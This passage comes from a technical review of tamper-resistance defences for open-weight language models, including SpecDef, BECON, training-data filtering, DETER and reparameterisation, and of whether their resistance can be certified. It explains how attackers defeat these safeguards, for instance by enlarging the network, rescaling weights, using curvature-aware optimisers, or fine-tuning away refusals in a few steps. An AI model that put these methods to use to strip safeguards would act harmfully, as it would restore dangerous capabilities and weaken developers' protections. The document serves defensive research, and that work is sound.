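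GPT-OSS-20B showed the same switch. With LoRA at the lowest learning rate tested, the undefended model reached 60 per cent in 580 steps. At a multiplier of 1,000, the runs averaged 16 steps and at least one succeeded. At 10,000, they all diverged.

The attacker tried to restore nudity to a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, that had been trained not to produce it. After the attack, 205 test prompts produced 311 instances of nudity with no further defence, 128 with an earlier method called IMMA and none with SpecDef. The model had produced 59 before the attack, and the count would have stayed near that level if the attack had simply taught it nothing, so the zero suggests that the attack broke the image generator.

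SpecDef itself did almost no damage, which is an advantage over TAR. Even with a multiplier of a billion, it changed Llama's scores on standard tests by at most one point.

Some optimisers estimate curvature and adjust their steps to it, which might let them get around SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues tried three of them on the relearning task. Sophia diverged in every run at a multiplier of 1,000, and AdaHessian did so at 10,000. Muon was the most successful: at 1,000 and its highest learning rate, it passed 60 per cent in 140 steps on average, faster than the 316 it took without SpecDef. At 100,000 it diverged every time. These optimisers estimate curvature only roughly, because the exact Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so their failure doesn't show that an optimiser with a better estimate would fail too.

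### Enough steps and too few steps

The theorems were supposed to cover more attacks than the experiments, so it matters what they prove about the fewest steps any attack needs.

The two classical formulas give a number of steps that is always enough for the attacker to succeed. Each proof starts from an upper limit on the error that remains after $k$ steps and finds how large $k$ must be for that limit to fall to $\epsilon$. Although the formulas have the form $k \ge \ldots$, they are not lower bounds on the steps an attacker needs, so they do not rule out success much earlier.

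A loss with two weights shows how large the difference can be. Let

$$L_h = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^6 \, b^2,$$

with both weights starting at zero. The largest curvature is a million and the solution is at distance 1. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the accelerated formula gives about 14,000 steps. Yet the gradient at the start is $(-1, 0)$, so one plain gradient step of size 1 reaches the minimum exactly. That depends on a lucky starting point, since any error in $b$ would explode at this step size. But an optimiser that divided each part of the gradient by its own curvature would need only one step from anywhere.

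Rosati and colleagues point out that no method using only gradients can have a better rate than Nesterov's. This is a worst-case result, meaning that some convex losses with a given $L$ and $D$ are hard for every such method. It would help a defender who could prove that the released model's harmful loss is one of the hard ones, but SpecDef's theorems do not show this.

There is a further problem, because a reparameterisation changes the distance as well as the curvature. In the toy model with output $ab$, hold $a$ fixed at $\alpha$ and train only $b$. The harmful loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha b - 2)^2$, its curvature is $\alpha^2$, and $b$ has to move from $1/\alpha$ to $2/\alpha$, a distance of $1/\alpha$. Then

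$$L D^2 = \alpha^2 \times \frac{1}{\alpha^2} = 1,$$

so the accelerated formula gives the same number of steps for every multiplier. Gradient descent with the matching step size, $1/\alpha^2$, solves the task in one step however large $\alpha$ is. In a deep network the two effects need not cancel so neatly, but SpecDef's theorems raise $L$ without any control over $D$.

Rosati and colleagues' proof is still useful. It shows that a developer can make the curvature as large as desired without changing the outputs, which forces an attacker who uses ordinary gradient descent on the network as released to take very small steps. Together with a minimum learning rate, this explains why the attacks in the experiments diverged. The proof is not a certificate, because it sets no lower bound on recovery time.

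### Why a larger network undoes the defence

The second half of the paper examines whether a cleverer form of convergence-rate control could be secure. Two theorems together show that a broad class of methods cannot be.

The first identifies where unbounded curvature can come from. It assumes a feed-forward network with inputs of limited size and activation functions that do not amplify differences much, with similar limits on their first two derivatives. Everything in such a network except the weight matrices can contribute only a bounded factor to the Hessian, so the curvature stays bounded if the matrices do. A developer who wants to raise the curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged therefore has to do it through the weight matrices.

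The second theorem gives the price of undoing this. If $M$ is the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the network, a network about $k$ times as large can compute the same outputs with no singular value above

$$M^{1/k}.$$

With $M$ at a million, the largest value falls to 1,000 if the attacker doubles the size of the network, to 100 if they triple it, and to 10 if they make it six times as large. The defender has to square the multiplier to make the attacker double the size of the network, so the size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $\alpha$.

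The theorem shows what is sufficient for an attack, which is all that is needed here, because a single feasible attack refutes a claim of resistance. However, it bounds singular values and not recovery time, so Rosati and colleagues checked by experiment that training works again after the attack. On Llama 3.1 with one defended layer and a multiplier of a billion, a modest enlargement let relearning pass 60 per cent in 30 steps, compared with 80 for the same model without SpecDef.

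They then defended every layer of SmolLM2, a small chat model with 360 million parameters. Without SpecDef, an attacker could remove its refusals within 10 steps. SpecDef's extra layers increased the model to 876 million parameters. Undoing the defence then required about 4 times as many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for 1 million and 10 times for 10 million. The tenfold figure seems to apply only to the enlarged layers, since the total rose less than sixfold, to 4.99 billion. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. At that speed, 100 steps take less than 13 minutes.

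The same tenfold increase in memory would matter more on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, where it could put the attack beyond a skilled developer with one machine, but it would not stop a professional team. Removing SpecDef may not even take this much memory. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge the compensating layers back into the model. They did not try to hide the layers because the general theorem implies that a hidden version could also be defeated.

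The limit is only partly proved. The first theorem covers methods that can raise curvature without bound, so it would not apply to a method that raised curvature by a fixed amount in some other way. Rosati and colleagues extend their conclusion to any defence that works by maximising the time to convergence, but this also depends on their case against bad minima and greater distance, which is persuasive but not a proof. They conclude that future work should look for methods that are not equivalent to controlling the convergence rate.

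### Accidents and adversaries

Rosati and colleagues use "safety" to mean resistance to accidents and "security" to mean resistance to deliberate attacks. They count harmless fine-tuning as an accident, along with training that rewards bad behaviour by mistake. They recommend convergence-rate control for safety but say it offers little protection against well-resourced attackers.

As they acknowledge, the recommendation has a large drawback because SpecDef blocks training on every kind of data. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (2025), had presented an earlier version as a lock on all further training. The lock prevents a model from losing its refusals by accident, but it also stops a hospital from adapting the model to its records. Many people download open weights to fine-tune them, so they would have good reason to look for a way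 to remove the lock. Once someone had published an unlocked copy, attackers could use it too.

Another approach is to make fine-tuning require more memory. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, from Apple, replaces parts of a model with deeper components that take more memory to train, while preserving the model's abilities. The paper reports resistance to attackers who fully know the method, but an attacker with more money can buy more memory.

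### Curvature for one kind of data

A more useful lock would slow harmful training and leave other training alone. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, by a team at Purdue University, shows when this is possible for a simple linear model. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

For a strongly convex loss, one with positive curvature in every direction, each step of gradient descent with a suitable constant step size multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most $1 - 1/\kappa$. That guarantees a hundredfold reduction in 44 steps when $\kappa$ is 10, and in about 4,600 when it is 1,000.

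The attacker trains one new layer on top of the features that the frozen model computes. The Purdue team call the model immunised if, compared with the raw inputs, these features make the condition number much larger for the harmful task and no larger for the ordinary task. The model must also stay about as good at the ordinary task as before.

Whether any features can do this depends on the data. Suppose the inputs have two components, with curvatures of 4 and 1 on the harmful task and 1 and 4 on the ordinary one. Both tasks start with a condition number of 4. Doubling the first component multiplies its curvature by 4, so the harmful task now has curvatures of 16 and 1, for a condition number of 16, and the ordinary task has 4 and 4, for a condition number of 1. But stretching the first component further raises both condition numbers in proportion, so the harmful one is never more than 16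 times the ordinary one. If both tasks had started with curvatures of 4 and 1, every such change would have affected them equally. The Purdue team prove more generally that no features can immunise the model when the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly.

Their training method adds one penalty that pushes the harmful task's condition number up and another that pushes the ordinary task's down. They prove that each penalty works alone with a small enough step, but they don't prove that the two work together. On a house-price dataset, predicting sale prices stood in for the harmful task. Its condition number rose about 19-fold, while the ordinary task's fell to about a twentieth of its original value. The attacker's training slowed even with the best step size at every step.

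They also tried image classifiers, which the theory does not cover, with recognising cars as the harmful task. On ResNet18, the harmful condition number rose by a factor of 2.4 and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 68 to 62 per cent. On a newer type of network, the condition number rose eightfold with no loss of accuracy. In all these tests the attacker trained only the last layer. Someone with the released weights can train the other layers too, and in the linear case can also reverse the change of features, because the theory assumes the change is invertible.

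Rosati and colleagues suggest combining this idea with SpecDef by tying the enlarged singular values to the directions that harmful data use. Developers would find a guarantee specific to one distribution of data much more attractive than a lock on all training, but it would raise two new difficulties. First, the developer would have to estimate the curvature from a finite sample of harmful examples. With enough examples, the estimate can be extended statistically to the rest of the distribution they came from, but an attacker may train on text from a different one. Second, dangerous biology shares much of its vocabulary and reasoning with ordinary biology, so the main directions of the two kinds of data may be close to aligned, and under the linear theory immunisation fails in that case. If the method still worked through the weight matrices, the work needed to undo it would also grow only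 with the logarithm of the multiplier.

### Flat regions and a bound in the right direction

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the condition-number argument has the same gap as SpecDef's. The factor $1 - 1/\kappa$ gives only an upper bound on the loss at each step, and the loss can fall faster than that bound. They therefore derived lower bounds on the loss remaining after a given number of steps, which a certificate requires.

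In these bounds the harmful gradient matters as well as the condition number. A single step shows why. For a convex loss, one step of gradient descent can lower it by at most

$$\eta \, \lVert \nabla L_h(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.1, each step lowers the loss by at most 0.0001, so lowering it by 0.5 takes at least 5,000 steps. If the gradient has length 1, the minimum falls to 50 steps. A defender should therefore place the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high and almost flat. SpecDef does the opposite in the toy model, where the multiplier $\alpha$ makes the gradient $\alpha$ times as long.

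The theorem requires full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, and a loss with positive curvature everywhere. Language model training meets neither condition in practice. The bounds also depend on the gradients at every point of the attack, but the developer can measure them only at release. If the slope steepens once the weights start to move, the lower bound soon drops to zero or below, where it is uninformative.

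Their method, BECON, uses a penalty much like Booster's to encourage a plateau, but gives extra weight to the examples whose loss changes most. A second part tries to raise the condition number, using the gradients of small groups of harmful examples to approximate curvature with little compute. In a fine-tuning-service test on maths problems with 20 per cent harmful data, ordinary safety training left a harmful score of 23.9. The curvature part alone reduced it to 20.1, the plateau part alone to 10.4 and the two together to 3.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from the plateau part, though adding the curvature part reduced the score further.

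BECON also slowed relearning on Zephyr. After training on 60 examples, the BECON model answered 36 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 63 per cent for the model that had undergone ordinary unlearning.

In the harder open-weight tests, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful data alone, for five passes at a range of learning rates, and measured the harmful score.

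| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 28.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.00001 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.00005 | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.0001 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| 0.001 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

BECON was by far the best of the three at low learning rates but no better than the others at the highest. More training also weakened it. At a rate of 0.00001, going from 5 passes to 50 raised its score from 1.0 to 50.2. Nguyen and colleagues say their theorem predicts this, since the guaranteed gap shrinks as the attacker takes more or larger steps. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

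## Deep Ignorance: filtered training data and the effect of reparameterisation

The defences described so far start from a finished model that already has the dangerous knowledge or ability, and change its weights somewhat. A model that is both harmful and useful therefore exists from the outset, and a short training run can usually get back to it. A developer who leaves hazardous material out of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, never creates that model. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of reviving knowledge it already had. EleutherAI, a research group, argues in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when users access the model through an interface the developer monitors, which rules it out for open weights.

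### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested training-data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many scientific papers and worked instructions.

The Deep Ignorance filter uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers related to biological threats. It flags any document containing two or more of these terms, and a small classifier can then check whether the document is hazardous. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, between 8 and 9 per cent of the data. The weak filter uses the classifier in the last stage of training and removes about 5 per cent of the documents there. In one test, the blocklist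 caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The full pipeline added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, but found that a model can easily score above chance on the original test without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used one version without those 405 questions and another that hides the answer options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both. They measured general ability as average accuracy on four standard tests.

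| Model | WMDP-Bio without the easy questions | WMDP-Bio with hidden options | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% | 58% |

Filtering removed much of the measured knowledge without visibly reducing general ability, whereas TAR's biology safeguard lowered the MMLU score by more than 12 points. A filtered model might have scored badly only because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them seems to reflect a real lack of knowledge.

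### 10,000 steps of relearning

The main attack trained the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology. It made two passes over the papers, totalling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models were still substantially resistant afterwards. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the attack used more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which contains no hazardous biology, quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

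O'Brien and colleagues do not consider a 10,000-step attack large, and it used only about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as pretraining. They expect data to be harder for an attacker to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they contain only a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how well it works in an attack.

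Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers made them much worse at using it, but no defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the abstract was then supplied with the questions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the extra help may be limited. This is less reassuring when the hard part is combining many passages.

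The benefit of filtering seems limited to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two smaller chat models from another team, one of which had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost anywhere.

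The models in Deep Ignorance handled only text, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of the same size, so it is uncertain how filtering would work on a frontier model.

### A much smaller budget in newer tests

A more recent experiment found far less resistance to fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens. Adding a standard unlearning method raised this to 150,000.

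These figures are not directly comparable with those from Deep Ignorance. Predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly, whereas Deep Ignorance tested knowledge of particular facts. The unfiltered model was also small and had probably learned little medicine, so it was easy to match. The result still shows that the resistance from filtering depends heavily on what the attacker wants to recover.

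DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that raises the model's loss on the most medical of the removed documents. At the largest model size, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. At the smallest size, the increase was only threefold. DETER reduced general ability slightly and ability in biology somewhat more. The trend with size is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of what the model trained on, and every method Glarou and Jaggi tested failed within their budget.

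### Zero information about the removed data

Even if filtering works well in practice, it may not support a guarantee. Rosati and colleagues examine this in their paper on information content, using the mutual information between the weights and the harmful data, $I(\mathcal{D}_H; \Theta)$. $\mathcal{D}_H$ is a harmful dataset drawn at random from everything such a dataset might contain, and $\Theta$ is the weights after training. If a perfect filter removes the dataset before training, the weights cannot depend on it, and the mutual information is zero.

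This is as complete as filtering can be, but the model may still know the subject. It can learn much of the same biology from permitted textbooks unrelated to the removed dataset. The one-weight model that recovers in a single step also has zero mutual information of this kind, so this measure alone cannot be used to show that recovery will be slow.

The same measure can also stay fixed while recovery time changes. Suppose a model's output is its single weight, which starts at zero. The model trains on ten safe examples labelled 0 and one harmful example labelled either $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at $\pm 0.5$. If it comes first, the ten safe examples shrink the weight to about $\pm 0.0005$. The weight's sign matches the harmful label in both cases, so the weight contains the same one bit of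 information. But an attacker who trains on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1 needs 12 steps to bring the loss below 0.01 if that example originally came last, and 19 if it came first.

Rosati and colleagues found a similar effect of training order in Pythia-160M when they moved a fixed block of training to different points in a longer run. An attacker could generally restore the ability in fewer steps when the block came later, though the effect was uneven. The researchers did not measure mutual information in these models, so only the toy example shows that mutual information can stay exactly the same.

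### Same outputs, different speeds

More generally, reparameterisation can change recovery time without changing the information in the weights, because it is reversible but alters how gradient descent moves the model.

Suppose a model's weights fall into two blocks, and multiplying the first by $a$ while dividing the second by $a$ leaves every output unchanged. Suppose also that one weight in each block has a gradient of 3, and the learning rate is 0.01. In the original model, a gradient step changes each of these two weights by 0.03.

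When $a = 10$, the first weight is ten times as large, so a given change to it has a tenth of the effect, and its gradient falls to 0.3. A step changes it by 0.003, which is equivalent to 0.0003 in the original model. The second weight is a tenth as large, and its gradient rises to 30. A step changes it by 0.3, which is equivalent to 3 in the original model. Scaling has multiplied the effective step size by 0.01 for the first weight and by 100 for the second.

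In general, the factors are $1/a^2$ and $a^2$. Training the rescaled model with plain gradient descent is the same as training the original one with

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta P \, \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} a^{-2} I & 0 \\ 0 & a^2 I \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix for each block. This is true at every step of the run. Rescaling may speed up an attack or slow it down, depending on which block the attacker needs to change and how large a step training can tolerate. SpecDef uses the same freedom to make training fail.

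Large language models contain many such pairs. Their attention mechanism, which determines how much each word draws on the others, depends on two matrices only through their product, so one can grow while the other shrinks. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that no standard optimiser removes the dependence on scaling if both versions use the same learning rate. With AdamW, whose steps barely depend on the size of the gradient, $a = 10$ gives factors of 0.1 and 10 instead of 0.01 and 100.

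Rescaling can affect later training in practice. When Kim rescaled a half-trained model with 124 million parameters, its immediate loss barely changed, but its perplexity at the end of training was 3.78 higher than in the original run. Balancing each pair of matrices so that both had the same overall size brought the final perplexity back to within 0.02 of the original. Testers could use this balanced form to give equivalent models a common starting point, but an attacker does not have to use it.

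*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that if several parts of a model can be rescaled separately, a suitable choice of scales can put those parts in any order of gradient size without changing any output. The size of a gradient at release is therefore weak evidence about the model's behaviour. Booster and BECON both try to make the harmful gradient small at release, but an attacker may be able to enlarge it again by rescaling.

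### A ceiling on certificates

A certificate may depend only on a measured property that reparameterisation does not change, such as a model's outputs or its mutual information with the harmful data. It can then promise no more than the recovery time of the fastest equivalent version. Rosati and colleagues express this as

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_g \, \tau_\epsilon(T_g(\theta); A).$$

Here $\gamma(\theta)$ is the measured property, $B$ is the certified bound and $T_g(\theta)$ runs over the equivalent versions. The right-hand side is the shortest recovery time among these versions under attack $A$.

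The BERT-Tiny model took 280 updates to relearn a distinction before rescaling and 25 after. A certificate based only on the model's outputs or information could therefore guarantee at most 25 updates, even for the original version. This comparison comes from one seed, and both versions did best at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so a higher rate might have changed the gap. The effect was smaller in Pythia-14M, where relearning 128 made-up associations took between 865 and 1,825 steps across six scalings.

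A useful certificate is still possible under this ceiling. The bound could be large if even the fastest equivalent version were slow, but the developer would have to prove that it is slow.

### The filtered model rescaled

Rosati and colleagues tested the strongly filtered and unfiltered Deep Ignorance models by training all their weights on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions, with another 100 held out. They ran each condition with three seeds, and each run made one pass through the training questions in 293 updates of plain gradient descent on small batches. Rescaling needed only one pass over the attention matrices and no extra data.

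| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling erased the filtered model's apparent resistance. A different scaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. So in a short attack like this, slow learning is not good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

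Rosati and colleagues go further and call the Deep Ignorance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Their experiment does not support such a broad claim, and later in the paper they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget. On the held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge, rescaling closed only about three-fifths of the gap. With 100 questions, the remaining six-point gap could be chance, but so could part of the improvement. They checked accuracy every 25 updates, so the difference between 125 and 150 updates is a single measurement interval.

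The result is harder to interpret because Rosati and colleagues used the full set of questions, including the 405 that models can answer without reading the question. The rescaled model may therefore have partly learned to spot the right kind of answer. The unfiltered model had scored 53 per cent on the full set in O'Brien and colleagues' tests before any attack, so an attacker would have used it as it was. Its rescaled version scored only 42.7 per cent on the held-out questions after training. Either the two teams' scores are not comparable, or this attack made the model worse at the task.

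The comparison is also incomplete. An attacker would choose the fastest version of either model, so the benefit of filtering is the gap between the fastest filtered model and the fastest unfiltered one. The retest reports a faster version of the filtered model but only a slower version of the unfiltered one. If rescaling could also speed up the unfiltered model, some of the gap might return.

The retest's attack was very different from the one in Deep Ignorance. It used test questions instead of scientific papers, one optimiser at one learning rate, and 293 updates instead of 10,000. Kim's theorem makes it likely that scaling would matter under other optimisers too, but it does not establish the size or direction of the effect. O'Brien and colleagues presented Deep Ignorance at the ICLR conference in 2026, before the retest appeared, and do not seem to have published a reply.

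The retest leaves the argument about data in Deep Ignorance largely intact. Rescaling changes how fast a model learns from examples but does not supply them. To teach a filtered model a thousand unrelated facts, an attacker must still find text that contains them or from which the model can infer them. This could make an attack difficult even if training takes few updates. The difficulty depends on how much of the material is already public and how much the model can infer from the biology left in its training data. A long attack that trains each model on the scientific papers, with the best scaling and optimiser for that model, would give a better estimate of how much protection filtering adds.

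## What the cases share and what a proof would require

The defences described so far differ in what they constrain and in what they leave an attacker free to do. In the table, "conditional theorem" means a theorem that holds only under stated assumptions, and "refutation" means an attack or theorem that disproves a claim made for the defence.

| Defence | What it constrains | What the attacker can still change | Support |
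|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning | Safe behaviour under small shifts in activations or weights | How far the weights move | Tests; longer attacks usually succeed |
| RepNoise | Activations on harmful text | Data order, learning rate, source of the examples | Tests; refuted by reshuffling the attack data |
| TAR | The model after simulated attacks of up to 64 steps | Optimiser, learning rate, schedule, length | Tests; a retest refuted the first claim, of thousands of steps |
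| PATCHER | The model after simulated attacks of 300 steps | Data, optimiser, loss | Tests; conditional theorem about one defence update, not about resistance |
| Booster | The fall in harmful loss after one harmful step | Every later step | Tests; longer attacks succeed |
| LoX | Position along the main directions of safety training | All other directions | Tests, with mixed results across models |
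| SEAM, CTRAP, SDD | A link between harmful progress and loss of ability | Ordinary data in the mix, choice of checkpoint | Tests, with some failures; for SDD, a theorem that collapse can happen |
| SpecDef | The largest curvature of the loss | Extra layers | Conditional theorem; a second theorem refutes security against informed attackers |
| BECON | The slope and curvature of the harmful loss at release | Size and number of steps | Conditional theorem for convex losses; tests fail at high learning rates |
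| Filtered training data | What the model learned before release | New data, scaling of the weights, text in the prompt | Tests of up to 10,000 steps; rescaling closed much of the gap in a short attack |

Every constraint applies to the released weights, to models close to them, or to a rehearsed attack. The attacker makes choices after release, and nothing in the weights can limit those choices. Zloczower and colleagues found the same in all fifteen defences they classified. None of the theorems gives a lower bound on a language model's recovery time.

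More recent work fits the pattern. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as geography facts and programming in Perl, from models with up to 8 billion weights. No single method removed the ability, withstood attack and spared related skills. In one test, they trained three models to keep refusing after an attacker deletes the direction in their activations that carries refusal. After that deletion, these models still refused at least 89 per cent of requests, while three models with ordinary refusal training refused none. But eight steps of fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate of all six models to 20 per cent or less.

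The defences differ more in what an attacker needs to beat them. RepNoise and TAR failed when the attacker reshuffled the data or raised the learning rate, neither of which requires extra resources. Undoing SpecDef on a small model took knowledge of the method and almost six times the memory. Filtering forces the attacker to find text on the missing subject, and it may be the hardest to get around because it doesn't leave the ability in place. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact.

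In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues also ran their learning-rate sweep on the filtered model. At the highest rate, the filtered model took about 126 steps to pass 60 per cent on biology questions, compared with 66 for TAR and 10 for an undefended Llama model. The filtered model has a different and weaker base, so some of that gap is not due to filtering.

### Why a guarantee needs a budget

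A released model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can overwrite all of them. If a harmful and useful model with the same architecture exists, an attacker can produce it by writing its weights over the released ones, whatever defence the developer applied. Such a model exists whenever fine-tuning an undefended version would produce one. An attacker with an unlimited budget can therefore reach every model with that architecture, and no choice of released weights can prevent this. The harmful capability would be out of reach only if the architecture were too small for the task, and an attacker could then enlarge it by adding layers.

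The attacker's obstacle is that they don't know which numbers to write into the weights. Finding them takes data, computing power and skill, so a guarantee can only be about how much of these resources an attack needs. Proud and Fram reach the same conclusion from the fact that an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. No safeguard can therefore guarantee that an attack will need more resources than training a new model would.

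A limit on training steps is not enough, because "every attack", read literally, includes one that already contains the harmful model's weights and copies them in a single step. The claim must either count the resources needed to obtain those weights or exclude attacks that start with them. Since attackers can share a harmful version, the guarantee is about the resources needed for the first successful attack.

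### A robust certificate

In their paper on information content, Rosati and colleagues call a certificate attack-relative if it covers a single attack and robust if it covers every attack in a family. Adding a threshold for usefulness to their recovery time gives

$$\tau_{\epsilon,\kappa}(\theta_0; A) = \min\{\, t \ge 0 : L_h(\theta_t) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ L_c(\theta_t) \le \kappa \,\},$$

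the first step at which one and the same model is both harmful and useful. A robust certificate is then a proved number $B$ such that

$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \tau_{\epsilon,\kappa}(\theta_0; A),$$

where the right-hand side is the shortest recovery time that any attack in the family achieves. Training is random, so the developer also has to state how reliably the bound holds.

Steps are only a rough measure of cost, since some steps are far more expensive than others. A bound on total cost would apply to

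$$C(A) = C_{\text{prep}}(A) + \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} c_t(A),$$

where $C_{\text{prep}}$ is the cost of collecting data and changing the model before training, and $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$.

The developer still has to specify what these symbols cover. Hossain and colleagues point out that studies of tamper resistance use different attacks, threat models and measures, which makes it hard to judge how promising a defence is.

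Even the threshold for harm depends on the format of the test questions. Proud and Fram used a standard unlearning method on two models' knowledge of geography. After the deepest edits, the models' accuracy at ranking possible sentence completions fell to between 47 and 60 per cent. When Proud and Fram instead asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer, the same models favoured the true one every time. Their condition for success therefore requires scores to stay low under every question format as well as every attack.

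The number format matters too. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release 16-bit ones, and rounding to a common 16-bit format erases any change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight. After an attack with eight examples and a very low learning rate, rounding removed 82 per cent of the Perl ability that the attack had recovered. At learning rates at least ten times higher, it removed almost none. An attacker can also avoid the rounding by keeping the 32-bit version.

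The permitted data are harder to define. A certificate that covers only known harmful datasets does not cover an attacker who writes new examples. Adding all openly harmful text is not enough either, because the outputs of safeguarded models may also help train harmful abilities, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes. The permitted optimisers should include unusual ones, because Rosati and colleagues found that optimisers which estimate curvature easily undid the defences that came before SpecDef.

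A proof must also account for changes made to the model before training. Rescaling the weights takes so little compute that a family of paths without it would be artificial, so the bound must hold for whichever equivalent version of the model trains fastest. Adding layers can also restore fast training, but it uses extra memory, which a bound on training steps would not include.

Finally, the developer has to state whether the family includes distillation and training from scratch. Rosati and colleagues exclude both, but the boundary is unclear, because an attacker might keep the first half of the released model and train the second half from scratch. It may be cleaner to define the family by cost, so that it includes every attack cheaper than building a comparable model.

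### A certificate for 200 updates

A simple certificate needs only the fact that a path between two points is at least as long as the straight line. Suppose a developer has proved that a model's harmfulness score changes by at most 2 for every unit of distance the weights move. The released model scores 0.1 and the threshold for harm is 0.5, so the attacker has to close a gap of 0.4. Every harmful model is then at least 0.2 away. If each update moves the weights by at most 0.001, no attack can succeed in fewer than 200 updates. In general,

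$$T \ge \frac{\Delta}{K s},$$

where $T$ is the number of updates, $\Delta$ is the gap, $K$ is the largest change in harmfulness per unit of distance and $s$ is the longest permitted step.

This is a valid robust certificate. It covers every dataset, every loss and every present or future optimiser whose steps stay within the limit. It also covers rescaling if the attacker must do it in steps within the same limit. It doesn't need a threshold for usefulness, because fewer than 200 updates cannot produce any harmful model.

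But the attacker chooses $s$. Steps of 0.01 reduce the guarantee to 20 updates, and steps of 0.2 reduce it to one. Ordinary attacks can take much larger steps. The attack on VAA, for example, could move the weights by about 2.5 in a single step, more than ten times the distance the proof covers. Keeping each step within 0.001 would require lowering the learning rate by a factor of about 2,500, which the attacker has no reason to do.

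The constant $K$ may be an even bigger problem. The developer has to prove that it holds for every model within reach, and the certified bounds on weight changes grow by a factor with each layer. If the best provable value is 2 million instead of 2, the formula gives 0.0002 updates, which is less than one and so rules out nothing. For a score based on the text a model writes, there may be no finite value, since a tiny change in the weights can flip the first word of an answer from a refusal to compliance. The developer would have to use a measure that changes smoothly, such as the probability of a harmful answer.

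### From distance to barriers

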